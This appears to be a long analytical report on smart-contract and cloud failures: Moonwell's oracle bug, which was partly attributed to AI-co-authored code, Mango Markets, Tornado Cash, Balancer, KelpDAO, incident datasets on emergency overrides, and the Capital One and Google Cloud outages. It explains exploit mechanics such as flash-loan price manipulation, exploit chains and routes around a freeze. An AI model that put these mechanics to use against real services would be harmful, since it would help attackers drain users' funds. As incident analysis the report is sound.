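The headline figure of "over $100 million" matches all the tokens that users claimed, including those they returned. The lasting loss was closer to $60 million. It fell on COMP holders, because the extra tokens in circulation diluted their share, but nobody lost money they had deposited.

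Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that services like Compound needed better processes for introducing changes, but that the episode did not cast doubt on whether they could operate safely. That seems fair but incomplete. A shorter delay would have given people less time to catch a malicious change, but Compound required the same wait for stopping a payment as for rewriting the program, even though stopping a payment is less dangerous. The outcome also depended on luck, since users returned or left alone well over half of the tokens.

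### Moonwell's price for cbETH

In February 2026, Moonwell, another lending service, could act faster than Compound had, but only on part of the problem. Borrowers on Moonwell deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little relative to the loan, the program lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. This process, called liquidation, normally protects the lenders.

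One of the tokens that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, which represents ether that its owner has committed to helping run the Ethereum network. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Its price in dollars is therefore

ether per cbETH × dollars per ether ≈ 1.12 × $1,960 ≈ $2,200.

On 15 February 2026, Moonwell's oracle stopped multiplying by the price of ether. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which quotes Moonwell's postmortem, the oracle reported the price of cbETH as about $1.12.

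A hypothetical borrower deposits 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrows $10,000. The program prices each cbETH at $1.12, so it values the collateral at $11.20. Someone can then pay off about $11 of the loan and take all 10 cbETH. The borrower keeps the $10,000 but has lost $22,000 of collateral, and has no reason to repay the remaining $9,989. Moonwell is left with bad debt, a loan that no collateral secures.

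Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell ended up with about $1.78 million of bad debt. MEXC's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* reports that, separately from this debt, about 181 borrowers had net losses of $2.68 million between 14 and 18 February.

The lending program applied its usual rule to a false input, a wrong price caused by a translation error in the oracle's code.

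Moonwell's monitoring systems detected the discrepancy, and the team put strict limits on new deposits and loans. This stopped people from using the wrong price to open new positions, but the team's emergency powers did not cover liquidations, so liquidators could still take existing borrowers' collateral. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a timelock that took five days in total. Nobody could skip them, so this was also a delayed correction.

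The case attracted attention because an AI system had helped write the code. One of Moonwell's main contributors made the change, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that the model co-authored. Its title overstates the evidence, because a co-author credit does not show who left out the multiplication. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

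Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor who had at first blamed the model later conceded that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still criticised the project's testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy similarly said that automated tests normally catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that here no test checked whether the price was plausible.

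According to Protos, this was Moonwell's third oracle malfunction in six months, and the three together caused over $7 million of bad debt. Protos does not link the earlier two to AI. The AI's part in this error is therefore uncertain, but the missing test and the five-day wait are well established.

### Mango Markets and the Eisenberg case

Moonwell's oracle reported the wrong market price. The oracle at Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain, reported real market prices, but a trader had pushed them up.

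WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's client briefing, recounts the facts as the court described them. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets, one betting that the price of the platform's token, MNGO, would rise and the other betting that it would fall. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other trading platforms, which raised the price. Mango Markets counted the first account's paper profit as collateral and let him borrow against it. When he sold the tokens, the price dropped, the second account showed a profit, and he borrowed against that too. He borrowed more than $100 million in total, nearly everything on the platform.

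The weakness was in how the program valued collateral. A bet on a million tokens that gains 50 cents per token shows a profit of $500,000, but that profit is poor security for a loan if the price will collapse as soon as the trader stops buying. A loan officer might have asked why an obscure token had suddenly shot up in value, but the program had no step for checking this.

The Mango Markets case is best described as a false input, although the price feed worked correctly and Eisenberg did not need to forge anything. Molly White reports a clearer example from December 2026, in which an attacker forged a price update to make a small amount of collateral on the Hydration blockchain look like billions of dollars, and took about $2.23 million. One could also call Mango Markets an unforeseen case, if its developers never considered that someone might buy up their token to borrow against it.

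Eisenberg said publicly that he had carried out a "highly profitable trading strategy" using legal trades on an open market. He later returned about $67 million under a settlement. US prosecutors charged him anyway. In April 2024 a jury in New York convicted him on all three counts, but in May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the verdict:

| Charge | Jury in 2024 | Judge in 2025 | Judge's reason |
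|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | Guilty | Conviction vacated | Prosecutors had not shown that the offence took place in New York |
| Commodities manipulation | Guilty | Conviction vacated | Same |
| Wire fraud | Guilty | Acquitted | Prosecutors had not proved a false statement |

Each decision prompted claims about whether "code is law". Bloomberg Tax's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) said the conviction undercut the idea. It also quoted a lawyer, Jonathan Schmalfeld, who had doubts about the fraud charge because Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine". After the reversal, the cryptocurrency news site DL News wrote that "code is law" had won in court.

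On the two commodities charges, the judge ruled only that New York was the wrong place for the trial. He found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, and prosecutors could still bring those charges elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted at the time that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to do so.

The wire fraud ruling came closer to the argument that the code allowed what Eisenberg did. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision. Prosecutors argued that by pressing "borrow", Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was sound. The judge replied that the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not made a false statement about it. The judge also found that the platform had no rule against manipulation and did not require repayment,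 so pressing a button labeled "borrow" was not a false statement either.

The acquittal therefore depended on Mango Markets having published so few rules. A similar platform with terms of service that banned manipulation might have led to a different result. WilmerHale also concludes from the case that what a platform's code permits can help decide whether someone deceived that platform, but did not make the trades on the other three platforms lawful, which the court judged by their effect on the wider market.

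Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal and filed their brief on 22 December 2025, as DL News reports in *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also say the judge ignored the platform's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. The dispute is partly about which texts set the rules. The DAO's terms said that nothing outside the code could add to it, whereas Mango Markets had no terms that excluded its user guide.

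The prosecutors also see nothing special about a program that makes loans by itself, since banks use software to approve loans too. People controlled the program at Mango Markets and paused it in response to what Eisenberg did. If the appeals court accepts this, deceiving an automated lender could count as fraud, much as deceiving a bank does. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Eisenberg has been serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime.

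### Tornado Cash

The people behind Mango Markets could pause their program, but nobody can pause or change the contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from. Users deposit ether in a shared pool and later withdraw it to a different address. To withdraw, they submit a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The contract pays anyone whose proof passes its check.

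The check relies on an elliptic curve called BN254. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure" against attackers with ordinary computers. White reports that the researchers did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, wrote separately that there was a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash with a single forged proof. The service held about $491 million at the time. Two other privacy services that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million.

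The warning does not cover Ethereum itself or ordinary wallets (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). But BN254 is built into Tornado Cash's contracts, and the only remedy is for users to withdraw. The foundation told them to do so over the coming weeks, without panicking. More than 5,000 ether left the largest pools within hours (Brooks, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation Warns Tornado Cash Users Over BN254 Risk*). At about $1,480 per ether, that is roughly $7.4 million, or 1.5% of what the service held.

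Not everyone accepts that the danger is immediate. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency storage devices, said that the public evidence did not establish a practical attack and might understate the computer memory an attack would need. EconoTimes' *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (2026) reported on 7 December that the foundation knew of no theft and had not described a working attack. Outsiders cannot judge the risk well without those details, but publishing them could help an attacker.

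So far there has been a warning but no loss. If someone does forge a proof, the contract will receive a false input and pay out as designed. The cause would be an unforeseen case, because the code relied on BN254 staying secure and made no provision for replacing it. There is already a delayed correction, and the delay is permanent. Users who have lost the secret note that proves their deposit, or who never hear the warning, will leave their ether in the pool.

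Withdrawing has risks too. The foundation warned users to keep their notes secret and to beware of fraudulent recovery services, because anyone who obtains a note can withdraw the money. A rush to withdraw could therefore lead to compromised approvals even if nobody ever breaks BN254. However, contracts that nobody can change protect users from an operator who might use an update to take their deposits.

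### How far case reports can be trusted

Case reports about smart contracts are unusually good at showing how a failure happened. The code and transactions are often public, so anyone can check that The DAO paid out before it updated balances, or that someone deleted Parity's library. It is much harder to establish why people made the mistake or missed it. Explanations often come from people or companies with something to protect, such as a company explaining its own error or a defendant facing prison.

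These case reports cannot show how often such failures happen. Moonwell had three oracle malfunctions in six months, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many price feeds it ran and how many changes it made to them without trouble. People also tend to write up cases with large losses or a surprising cause, not loans that a program handled correctly.

This selection also affects how safeguards look. At Compound and Moonwell, people could watch the losses grow while they waited for a fix. When a timelock deters an attacker from trying to push through a malicious change, there may be nothing to report. Judging whether such delays are worthwhile requires data on many incidents, including those in which someone intervened in time.

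## Incident datasets: what causes contract losses and when intervention limits them

Researchers have collected incidents from public archives, recorded the cause and loss for each, and counted them to measure how often each cause occurs, which individual case reports can't show. Their results depend heavily on which incidents they include and on a handful of very large thefts.

### Where attacks on contracts begin

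Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced the origins of 50 severe attacks on Ethereum and compatible networks between 2022 and early 2025. The attacks cost $1.09 billion. The researchers chose them from 337 incidents, favouring the largest losses and leaving out thefts that involved no fault in a contract, such as those carried out with a stolen key.

| Origin | Attacks | Share of losses | Example |
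|---|---|---|---|
| Economic design | 12 | 35% | Euler, a lending service on which borrowers could profit by liquidating themselves |
| Governance and lifecycle | 12 | 29% | Nomad, where a wrong setting during an upgrade made every withdrawal message valid |
| Outside dependencies | 12 | 20% | Inverse Finance, which trusted a price that an attacker could move |
| Coding | 14 | 16% | Fei Rari, which had the same kind of bug as The DAO |

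The attacks divide almost evenly by number. The loss column adds up the figures that Rezaei and colleagues list for each attack. Losses are less evenly divided, but Euler and Nomad alone account for 35% of the total. Without Euler, economic design's share of the losses would fall to 20%. The list also includes one attack, on a service called LI.FI, twice.

These origins overlap with the failure types in this report. Flawed economic design mostly corresponds to unforeseen cases, outside dependencies to false inputs, and coding faults to translation errors. Governance and lifecycle covers both excess permission and compromised approval. At the company Infini, for example, a former developer's access was still active, and the loss was $49.5 million. Delayed correction has no matching origin because the researchers studied how each attack began, not why nobody stopped it.

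Only 19 of the 50 attacks depended on a code defect alone. The rest involved a human mistake or what Rezaei and colleagues call an exploit chain, in which one weakness gives access to another. The attack on Sturdy Finance, a lending service, combined an interrupted transaction with a false price. In an invented example of such an attack, a pool holds $100 and has issued 100 shares, so a lender values each share at $1. When someone withdraws half, the pool cancels 50 shares and then pays out the money in several steps. If the attacker's program gains control after the first $20 leaves, the pool holds $80 against 50 shares. The lender now values each share at $1.60 and lends too much against it.

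The lender's formula is correct and no money goes missing from the pool, so reviewing the code of either one alone would not reveal the fault. It appears only when the two run together. In the attack chains the researchers mapped, price manipulation was always the later step, which the attacker reached through an interrupted transaction, a missing access check or an abused privilege.

### What auditors find and what thieves take

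Many services pay a security firm to audit their code for faults, usually before release. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 such firms with 218 thefts from the archive of rekt.news, a site that documents them. Both collections cover January 2022 to March 2026, and the thefts total $7.76 billion.

| Category | Share of audit findings | Share of losses |
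|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Oracle and price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy (The DAO's bug) | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | negligible | 19.5% |

Stolen keys and deceived people thus account for 43.9% of the losses. Beyer's headline figure of 49.6% also includes tampering with software or services the victim relied on, and attacks on voting systems. Most of these are compromised approvals. An auditor who reads one version of a program can't see how its owners store their keys or whether they check what they sign.

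About 48% of the thefts hit services that had received at least one public audit. This does not show that audits are ineffective, and Beyer does not claim that it does. Of the 12 largest thefts from audited services, nine had causes outside the usual scope of an audit. Measuring the benefit of audits would also require knowing how many audited services had no thefts. Developers generally fix what auditors report, so a good audit makes the faults it looks for rarer among later thefts. The faults that auditors find would therefore differ from those that cause losses even if every audit were perfect.

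The shares of losses also depend heavily on a few large thefts. Eight thefts make up 50.6% of the total, and the largest, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, makes up 18.4%. Leaving out Bybit would reduce the human-related share from 49.6% to about 38%. Changing how one theft is labelled can matter almost as much. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network in 2022 as the compromise of five of nine keys, yet counts only $502 million of human-related losses for that year, so Ronin must be in another category. Counting it as human-related would raise the share from 49.6% to about 58%.

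The exchange Binance obtained a $6.5 billion freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi after a later theft, on 29 October 2026 (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). If the loss was close to that sum, it was nearly as large as the combined losses from all 218 thefts in Beyer's dataset, and including it could change the results again.

### Manipulated prices and balances

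*Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower group of 276 attacks between October 2020 and March 2026, which cost $524 million. In each, the attacker distorted a value that a contract relied on, such as a price, an exchange rate or a pool's balance.

One of their examples is EGD Finance, which paid rewards in its own token and calculated the token's price from a trading pool. Many such pools keep the product of their two balances constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, so the product is 1,000,000 and a token costs $1. A user with a $100 reward should receive 100 tokens. An attacker borrows 9,000 tokens and sells them to the pool, which now holds 10,000 tokens and $100. The price has dropped to one cent, so the $100 reward pays 10,000 tokens. The attacker then buys back the 9,000 tokens and returns them. Ignoring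 fees, the attacker ends up with 9,900 more tokens than the reward should have paid.

The attacker needs no capital for this. A *flash loan* provides any available sum without collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay it, the network cancels the whole transaction.

In 27% of the attacks, the contract trusted a market price directly, as EGD Finance did. In another 26%, a token's own code or permissions let someone improperly change a pool's balances, which produced the false price. Auditors rarely reported such faults. Of 91 related findings from the auditing platform Code4rena, 34% concerned a service's internal accounting, compared with about 20% of the attacks. So audit findings and attacks differ even within this one class of failure, which does not involve stolen keys.

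The best automated tool that Wu and colleagues ran on the whole collection detected only 139 attacks, or 50.4%. It works mainly by examining the attacker's program, so developers cannot use it to check in advance whether a service is safe. Another tool detected 134 attacks but also raised false alarms about 54 of 441 applications that the researchers treated as sound.

### Why the shares disagree

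| Dataset | Incidents | Average loss | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | 50 | $22 million | Thefts without a contract fault |
| Beyer | 218 | $36 million | Frauds by a project's own founders |
| Wu and colleagues | 276 | $2 million | Access control and reentrancy |

A dataset that excludes simple key theft cannot show that key theft is the leading cause of losses. Beyer's dataset includes 24 thefts from centralised exchanges, companies that hold customers' money. These thefts account for 29% of the losses, so the study covers cryptocurrency theft in general, not only smart contract failures.

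Researchers also label the same event differently. Rezaei and colleagues attribute Nomad's loss to a botched upgrade, while Beyer counts it among signature attacks. Wu and colleagues list Moonwell's loss of February 2026 as an attack, although Moonwell's own faulty update caused it. None of these labels is plainly wrong, since each refers to a different step in the events that led to a loss.

None of the three gives a failure rate either, because none counts the contracts that ran without trouble. Beyer cites an earlier study by Perez and Livshits, which found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers apparently leave most faults unexploited, perhaps because the contracts hold too little to steal.

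### How often people stepped in

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 to study what overrides achieved. They set aside ten economic collapses, such as the exchange FTX's, and 94 other cases in which no emergency power could have helped. They judged that someone could in theory have intervened in the remaining 601, which caused $9.6 billion in losses, and found that someone did in 130 of them.

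Those 130 cases account for $7.5 billion of the losses, or 78%, but this measures the size of the incidents, not the amount saved. The share may be high because people intervened mainly in large thefts, or because large thefts are better documented. The figures also don't show how many of the other 471 services had an emergency power that nobody used.

Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome of 52 cases, which they grouped by who made the decision. Key holders are a fixed group who can act directly. A council is a committee with a limited emergency mandate. In a vote, token holders or the people who run the network decide.

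| Who decided | Cases | Time to containment | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | about 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The 87.8% success figure is the average of five scores (100% three times, 73% and 66%), not the proportion of cases that went well. The 73% is for a theft in which responders froze $162 million of $220 million, so the scores apparently measure the share of the money saved.

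Voting was the slowest method and had the best results, but this doesn't show that it works best, because the incidents were not assigned to methods at random and the votes dealt with a different problem. One was the fork after The DAO, when the stolen ether had been stuck for weeks. In two others, operators had frozen the money before anyone voted. A fourth responded to a fall in the price of a stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Elem and Talmon accept that these results reflect recovery more than containment. They moved two cases to other groups after a reviewer questioned the figure, which leaves five votes, too few to support a general rate.

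They also describe councils as the "sweet spot" between speed and accountability, partly because 54.4% is higher than 38.0%. That is weak evidence, because there are only nine councils. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible when they can range from 0% to 100%, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 15 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 16 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. Services with councils may also be larger and better prepared than services where a few developers hold the keys.

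The ranking of response times is easier to believe, since a few key holders can act sooner than thousands of voters. However, the times are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out how long an attack goes unnoticed, which was six days in the Ronin theft.

Elem and Talmon express the choice between these arrangements as a cost to minimise:

C + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B).

C is the standing cost of having the power at all, because users trust the service less. Pr(h) is the probability of an incident of type h, T the time to contain it, D(h) the loss per minute and B the disruption to bystanders. The formula has no upper limit on losses, whereas a real service can lose only what it holds. Take an invented service with $50 million:

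| Speed of the attack | Loss if contained in 30 minutes | In 75 minutes | In 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one transaction | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 million a minute | $30 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100,000 a minute | $3 million | $7.5 million | $50 million |

A faster override helps only when the attack lasts longer than the response. Euler was solvent at 08:56 on 13 March 2023 and $197 million short four minutes later. It had no immediate override, and one that took 30 minutes to act would not have saved the money. Euler recovered funds by negotiating with the attacker.

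For very fast attacks, Elem and Talmon point to a newer method in which developers list conditions that should never occur, and the network's operator rejects any transaction that would cause one. They say the method produces no false positives by construction, but this means only that it blocks nothing except what the listed conditions forbid. If a developer words a condition too broadly, the system will block legitimate payments, and it will let through any attack that doesn't cause a listed condition.

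Elem and Talmon also argue that losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few huge values dominate. They cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with p < 0.001 as confirmation. Ordinarily, this test assumes that the data fit the proposed distribution, and a small p-value is a reason to reject the fit. Unless they tested something else, the result is evidence against a power law. Whatever the exact distribution, fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents account for about 80% of the losses.

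### Balancer's expired pause windows

Averages across different kinds of incidents cannot isolate the effect of an override. One theft comes closer because the same flaw affected some contracts that people could pause and some that they could not.

Balancer runs pools in which people trade tokens. On 3 November 2025 attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million across nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). In certain trades the program rounded a value down when it should have rounded it up. If a trade should cost 10.9 units and the program charges 10, the buyer underpays by about 8%. The error is negligible on a trade of a billion units, but the attackers could make it significant by pushing a pool's balances very low, then repeat the trade many times.

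Balancer could pause its pools only for a fixed period, so that they would eventually become immutable. That period had ended for the version 5 pools but not for version 6. According to ForkLog, an automatic system run by the security company Hypernative paused the version 6 pools, which escaped heavy losses, while version 5 took most of the damage. rekt.news' *Balancer* puts the pause at about 20 minutes after the first alert. Balancer said that "any pools that could be paused have been paused" (quoted in Payment Expert, 2025).

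This comparison is still not an experiment. The pools differed in age and size, and the attackers may have chosen which to empty first. But the developers, the flaw and the day were the same, so the pause window is a much likelier explanation for the different outcomes than anything in the averages for key holders and councils.

The security firm OpenZeppelin had reviewed earlier versions of Balancer's code, but Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the firm, say the developers added the exploitable part after those reviews. The pause windows expired on a set date, regardless of how well the code had been tested by then. Elem and Talmon recommend tying the expiry to a security milestone instead, such as formal verification or a long period of public testing without a serious finding.

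Responders protected or recovered 38% of the money, according to Balancer's post-mortem as reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. The pause was only one of several measures. StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, recovered $20.7 million by using a special power to destroy the attacker's tokens and create new ones under its own control. Gnosis Chain, a separate blockchain, froze $9.4 million and recovered it a month later through a hard fork.

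### Freezes on Sui and Sonic

In May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic error to take about $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who process its transactions, refused any sent from two addresses that held $162 million. This stopped the attacker from moving that money, but nobody could return it because transferring it still required the attacker's signature.

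Cetus therefore asked for a vote on changing the software to recover the funds. Sui weights votes by stake, the tokens that people commit to running the network. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, and 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The money went to a multisig that needed four of six signatures. Elem and Talmon count this as one of their five votes, but the validators' freeze stopped the money from leaving, and the vote gave a mandate to return it.

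A freeze on the Sonic blockchain worked less well. Thieves also took $3.4 million from Beets, a service on Sonic that reused Balancer's code, according to Bankless. Within two hours, Sonic's developers froze the suspected addresses, which blocked transfers sent directly from them. But many tokens also let their holder sign a permission for someone else to move them, and the freeze did not block that. The thieves signed such permissions and moved the tokens through an unfrozen address. About 78.5% of the money was lost.

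The freeze was also a rule in code, and it had its own translation error. Sonic meant to stop the money from moving, but its rule only stopped certain addresses from sending it. Rezaei and colleagues describe an even simpler failure at Seneca, a lending service that lost $6.4 million. Its developers had written pause functions but marked them as internal, so no one could call them from outside the contract during the attack. Because emergency functions are rarely used, such mistakes can go unnoticed until an emergency.

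### KelpDAO and the single verifier

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its owners have committed to supporting various services. A *bridge* lets people move rsETH between blockchains by locking it on one and releasing it on another when a message confirms the matching transaction. Outside verifiers, acting as an oracle, check the message. KelpDAO's bridge had one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the messaging system.

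*The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), an analysis by the security company BlockSec, reconstructs the attack of 18 April 2026. Attackers had taken over two of the servers that the verifier queried about the other blockchain. They flooded the remaining servers with traffic so that the verifier fell back on the two they controlled. Those two reported a transaction that had never taken place, the verifier confirmed it, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The receiving side accepted message number 308, although the sending side had sent only 307 messages.

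OpenZeppelin concluded that every contract had worked as designed and that an ordinary audit would not have revealed the problem. The firm sells continuous security reviews as the solution, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the public evidence supports it. The contracts acted on a false input, like Moonwell's wrong price, except that an attacker forged this one. LayerZero and KelpDAO dispute who chose the weak setting. LayerZero said it had recommended several verifiers, and KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was the documented default.

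KelpDAO paused its contracts within 46 minutes, too late to stop the first theft but in time to block a second attempt worth about $95 million. By then the attacker was depositing the rsETH as collateral at Aave, a lending service, and borrowing other tokens against it. Aave's program still valued the rsETH at the full market price and lent up to 93% of that value. Two competing services lent only 72% and about 75%.

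Aave's emergency group froze the rsETH markets the next day. On 20 April it also froze lending in WETH, a form of ether, on five networks. The attacker had been active on only two of them, but without the freeze, anyone holding the unbacked rsETH could have drained the remaining pools in the same way. The five markets had held about $6.7 billion before the attack, mostly from people who had nothing to do with KelpDAO. This disruption belongs under B in Elem and Talmon's formula, but no one has worked out what it cost.

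Some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. index.vn reports that nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council voted to act. More than two days after the theft, the council moved 30,766 ether out of the attacker's address without the attacker's signature. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the ether at about $71.1 million.

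The council did this by briefly changing the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The new version let the council send an instruction that appeared to come from the attacker's address. The council changed the contract, moved the ether and restored the old version in a single transaction. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money. By 22 April the attacker had already dispersed, or was dispersing, about 46% of the proceeds.

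### The case against standing overrides

ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* reported that the council's action led to an argument about decentralisation. BlockSec considers the decision right by most reasonable standards, but points out that the same method could move anyone's assets on Arbitrum. Customs and procedures, rather than code, restrain the council. Many users presumably believed that nobody could move their money without their key.

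Powers of this kind also attract attackers. In 2022 an attacker used a flash loan to borrow enough votes to pass a proposal at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, and took $181 million. At OKX DEX, a trading service, an attacker used a compromised administrator's key to take control of upgrades, causing a loss of $2.7 million. The thieves at Bybit got signers to approve a disguised upgrade. No published dataset compares the losses caused through such powers with the losses they prevented. Beyer's figures for stolen keys don't separate keys that could change or pause a contract from keys that only gave access to money.

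Distrust is even harder to measure. Elem and Talmon ran 271 posts about interventions through a program that scores the emotional tone of words from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, which they read as a sign that communities tend to accept intervention. An average so close to zero is very weak evidence, and word scores don't distinguish anger at a thief from anger at a council. They concede that the standing cost in their formula is a tool for thinking that designers cannot measure with confidence.

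Some evidence suggests that people care who holds the power to intervene. Elem and Talmon cite a Bybit survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could freeze funds and 19 more could add the ability with small changes. VeChain, one of the networks on the list, objected that its blocklist came from a community vote and was not under its developers' control. After recovering its tokens, StakeWise began a vote on giving up the power it had used to do so. Giving up that power would ease the distrust but leave StakeWise without the same remedy next time.

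Arbitrum has kept its council's emergency power, and the council used it again in early November 2026 to move funds connected with the Binance theft. This revived the debate about the council's role, according to Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026). A vote on giving Binance 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's ARB tokens has since passed its quorum, with 160.6 million ARB in favour against a threshold of 150 million, as CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports. Elem and Talmon warn that emergency powers tend to become routine, citing Israel's state of emergency, renewed repeatedly since 1948. Two uses in seven months, both after very large thefts, don't establish such a pattern, but they make it harder to describe the power as a last resort that nobody expects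 the council to use.

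## Cloud access control: case reports and measurements of permissions in use

A company's cloud policies and the logs of what its programs did are usually private, whereas anyone can read the code that Arbitrum's council changed and the transaction in which it moved the money. The public learns about cloud failures mainly when a court, a regulator or the company itself publishes an account. Many of the figures on everyday practice come from firms that sell security products.

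### Capital One's firewall role

Capital One, one of the largest US banks, had moved most of its customer-facing systems to AWS by 2019. That July, it announced that an outsider had obtained personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, reconstructs the attack from the FBI's investigation and outside technical analyses.

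The bank used a web application firewall (WAF), a program meant to block harmful requests to a website. A configuration mistake let outsiders make the firewall's server send requests on their behalf. The attacker used this to obtain temporary credentials from an AWS service that supplies them to programs running on the server. The credentials belonged to a role, an identity that a program takes on to gain certain permissions. The role's name ended in "WAF-Role", so the bank had presumably created it for the firewall.

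On 22 March 2019 the attacker used the credentials to copy nearly 30 gigabytes from the bank's storage buckets (AWS's containers for files). According to the FBI, the attacker had access to more than 700 buckets. The data included about 144,700 Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers, and the Social Insurance numbers of about a million Canadians (American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*). Capital One had encrypted some of the data but said the intruder's access also made it possible to decrypt that data.

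AWS applied the bank's policy correctly, since the credentials were valid and the role had permission to read the files. The credentials were stolen, so this was a compromised approval, but the role's excess permissions determined how much the attacker could take. A firewall probably has no need to read credit card applications. If the role could have read only the firewall's own settings, the same configuration mistake would have exposed only those.

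On 17 July a stranger emailed Capital One that its data was on a public website. Two days later, almost four months after the theft, the bank determined that someone had broken in. Its logs had recorded the attacker's commands, but nobody had acted on them. The bank had even supported the development of Cloud Custodian, a tool for monitoring compliance across its AWS accounts.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC criticised the bank's risk assessment before moving to the cloud, its network security, its protection against data loss and its handling of alerts. It also found that internal audit had missed numerous weaknesses and that the board had not held managers to account for some that the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, which don't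 mention the role's permissions. In announcing the fine, the OCC (2020) added that the bank had not corrected the deficiencies in time.

The evidence that the role had excess permissions therefore comes from the technical accounts. Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank managed access without applying least privilege, and SC Media's *Cloud Infrastructure IAM Lessons from the Capital One Breach* also calls the role over-provisioned. Snyk's *A Technical Analysis of the Capital One Cloud Misconfiguration Breach* (2019) includes a statement from AWS that tricking the server into forwarding requests was not the primary factor. AWS had an interest in saying so, because its own service had supplied the credentials. But the 700 buckets are strong evidence that the role was too broad, regardless of who was to blame for letting the attacker in.

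### Google Cloud's blank fields

Capital One's system for checking requests worked, but the policy it enforced allowed too much access, whereas Google Cloud's checking system itself crashed on 12 June 2025.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. Requests to Google Cloud go through Service Control, a program that helps check whether each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Copies of the program run in each region and read policies from a regional database.

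On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region to catch problems early, but the faulty part ran only when a policy used the new check, and none did yet. On 12 June someone entered a policy change that contained blank fields, and the database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control tried to read the missing data and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

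| Time from the start of the incident | Google's response |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| 25 minutes | A switch that disables the faulty check is ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch is in place everywhere, and regions are recovering |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region recovers |

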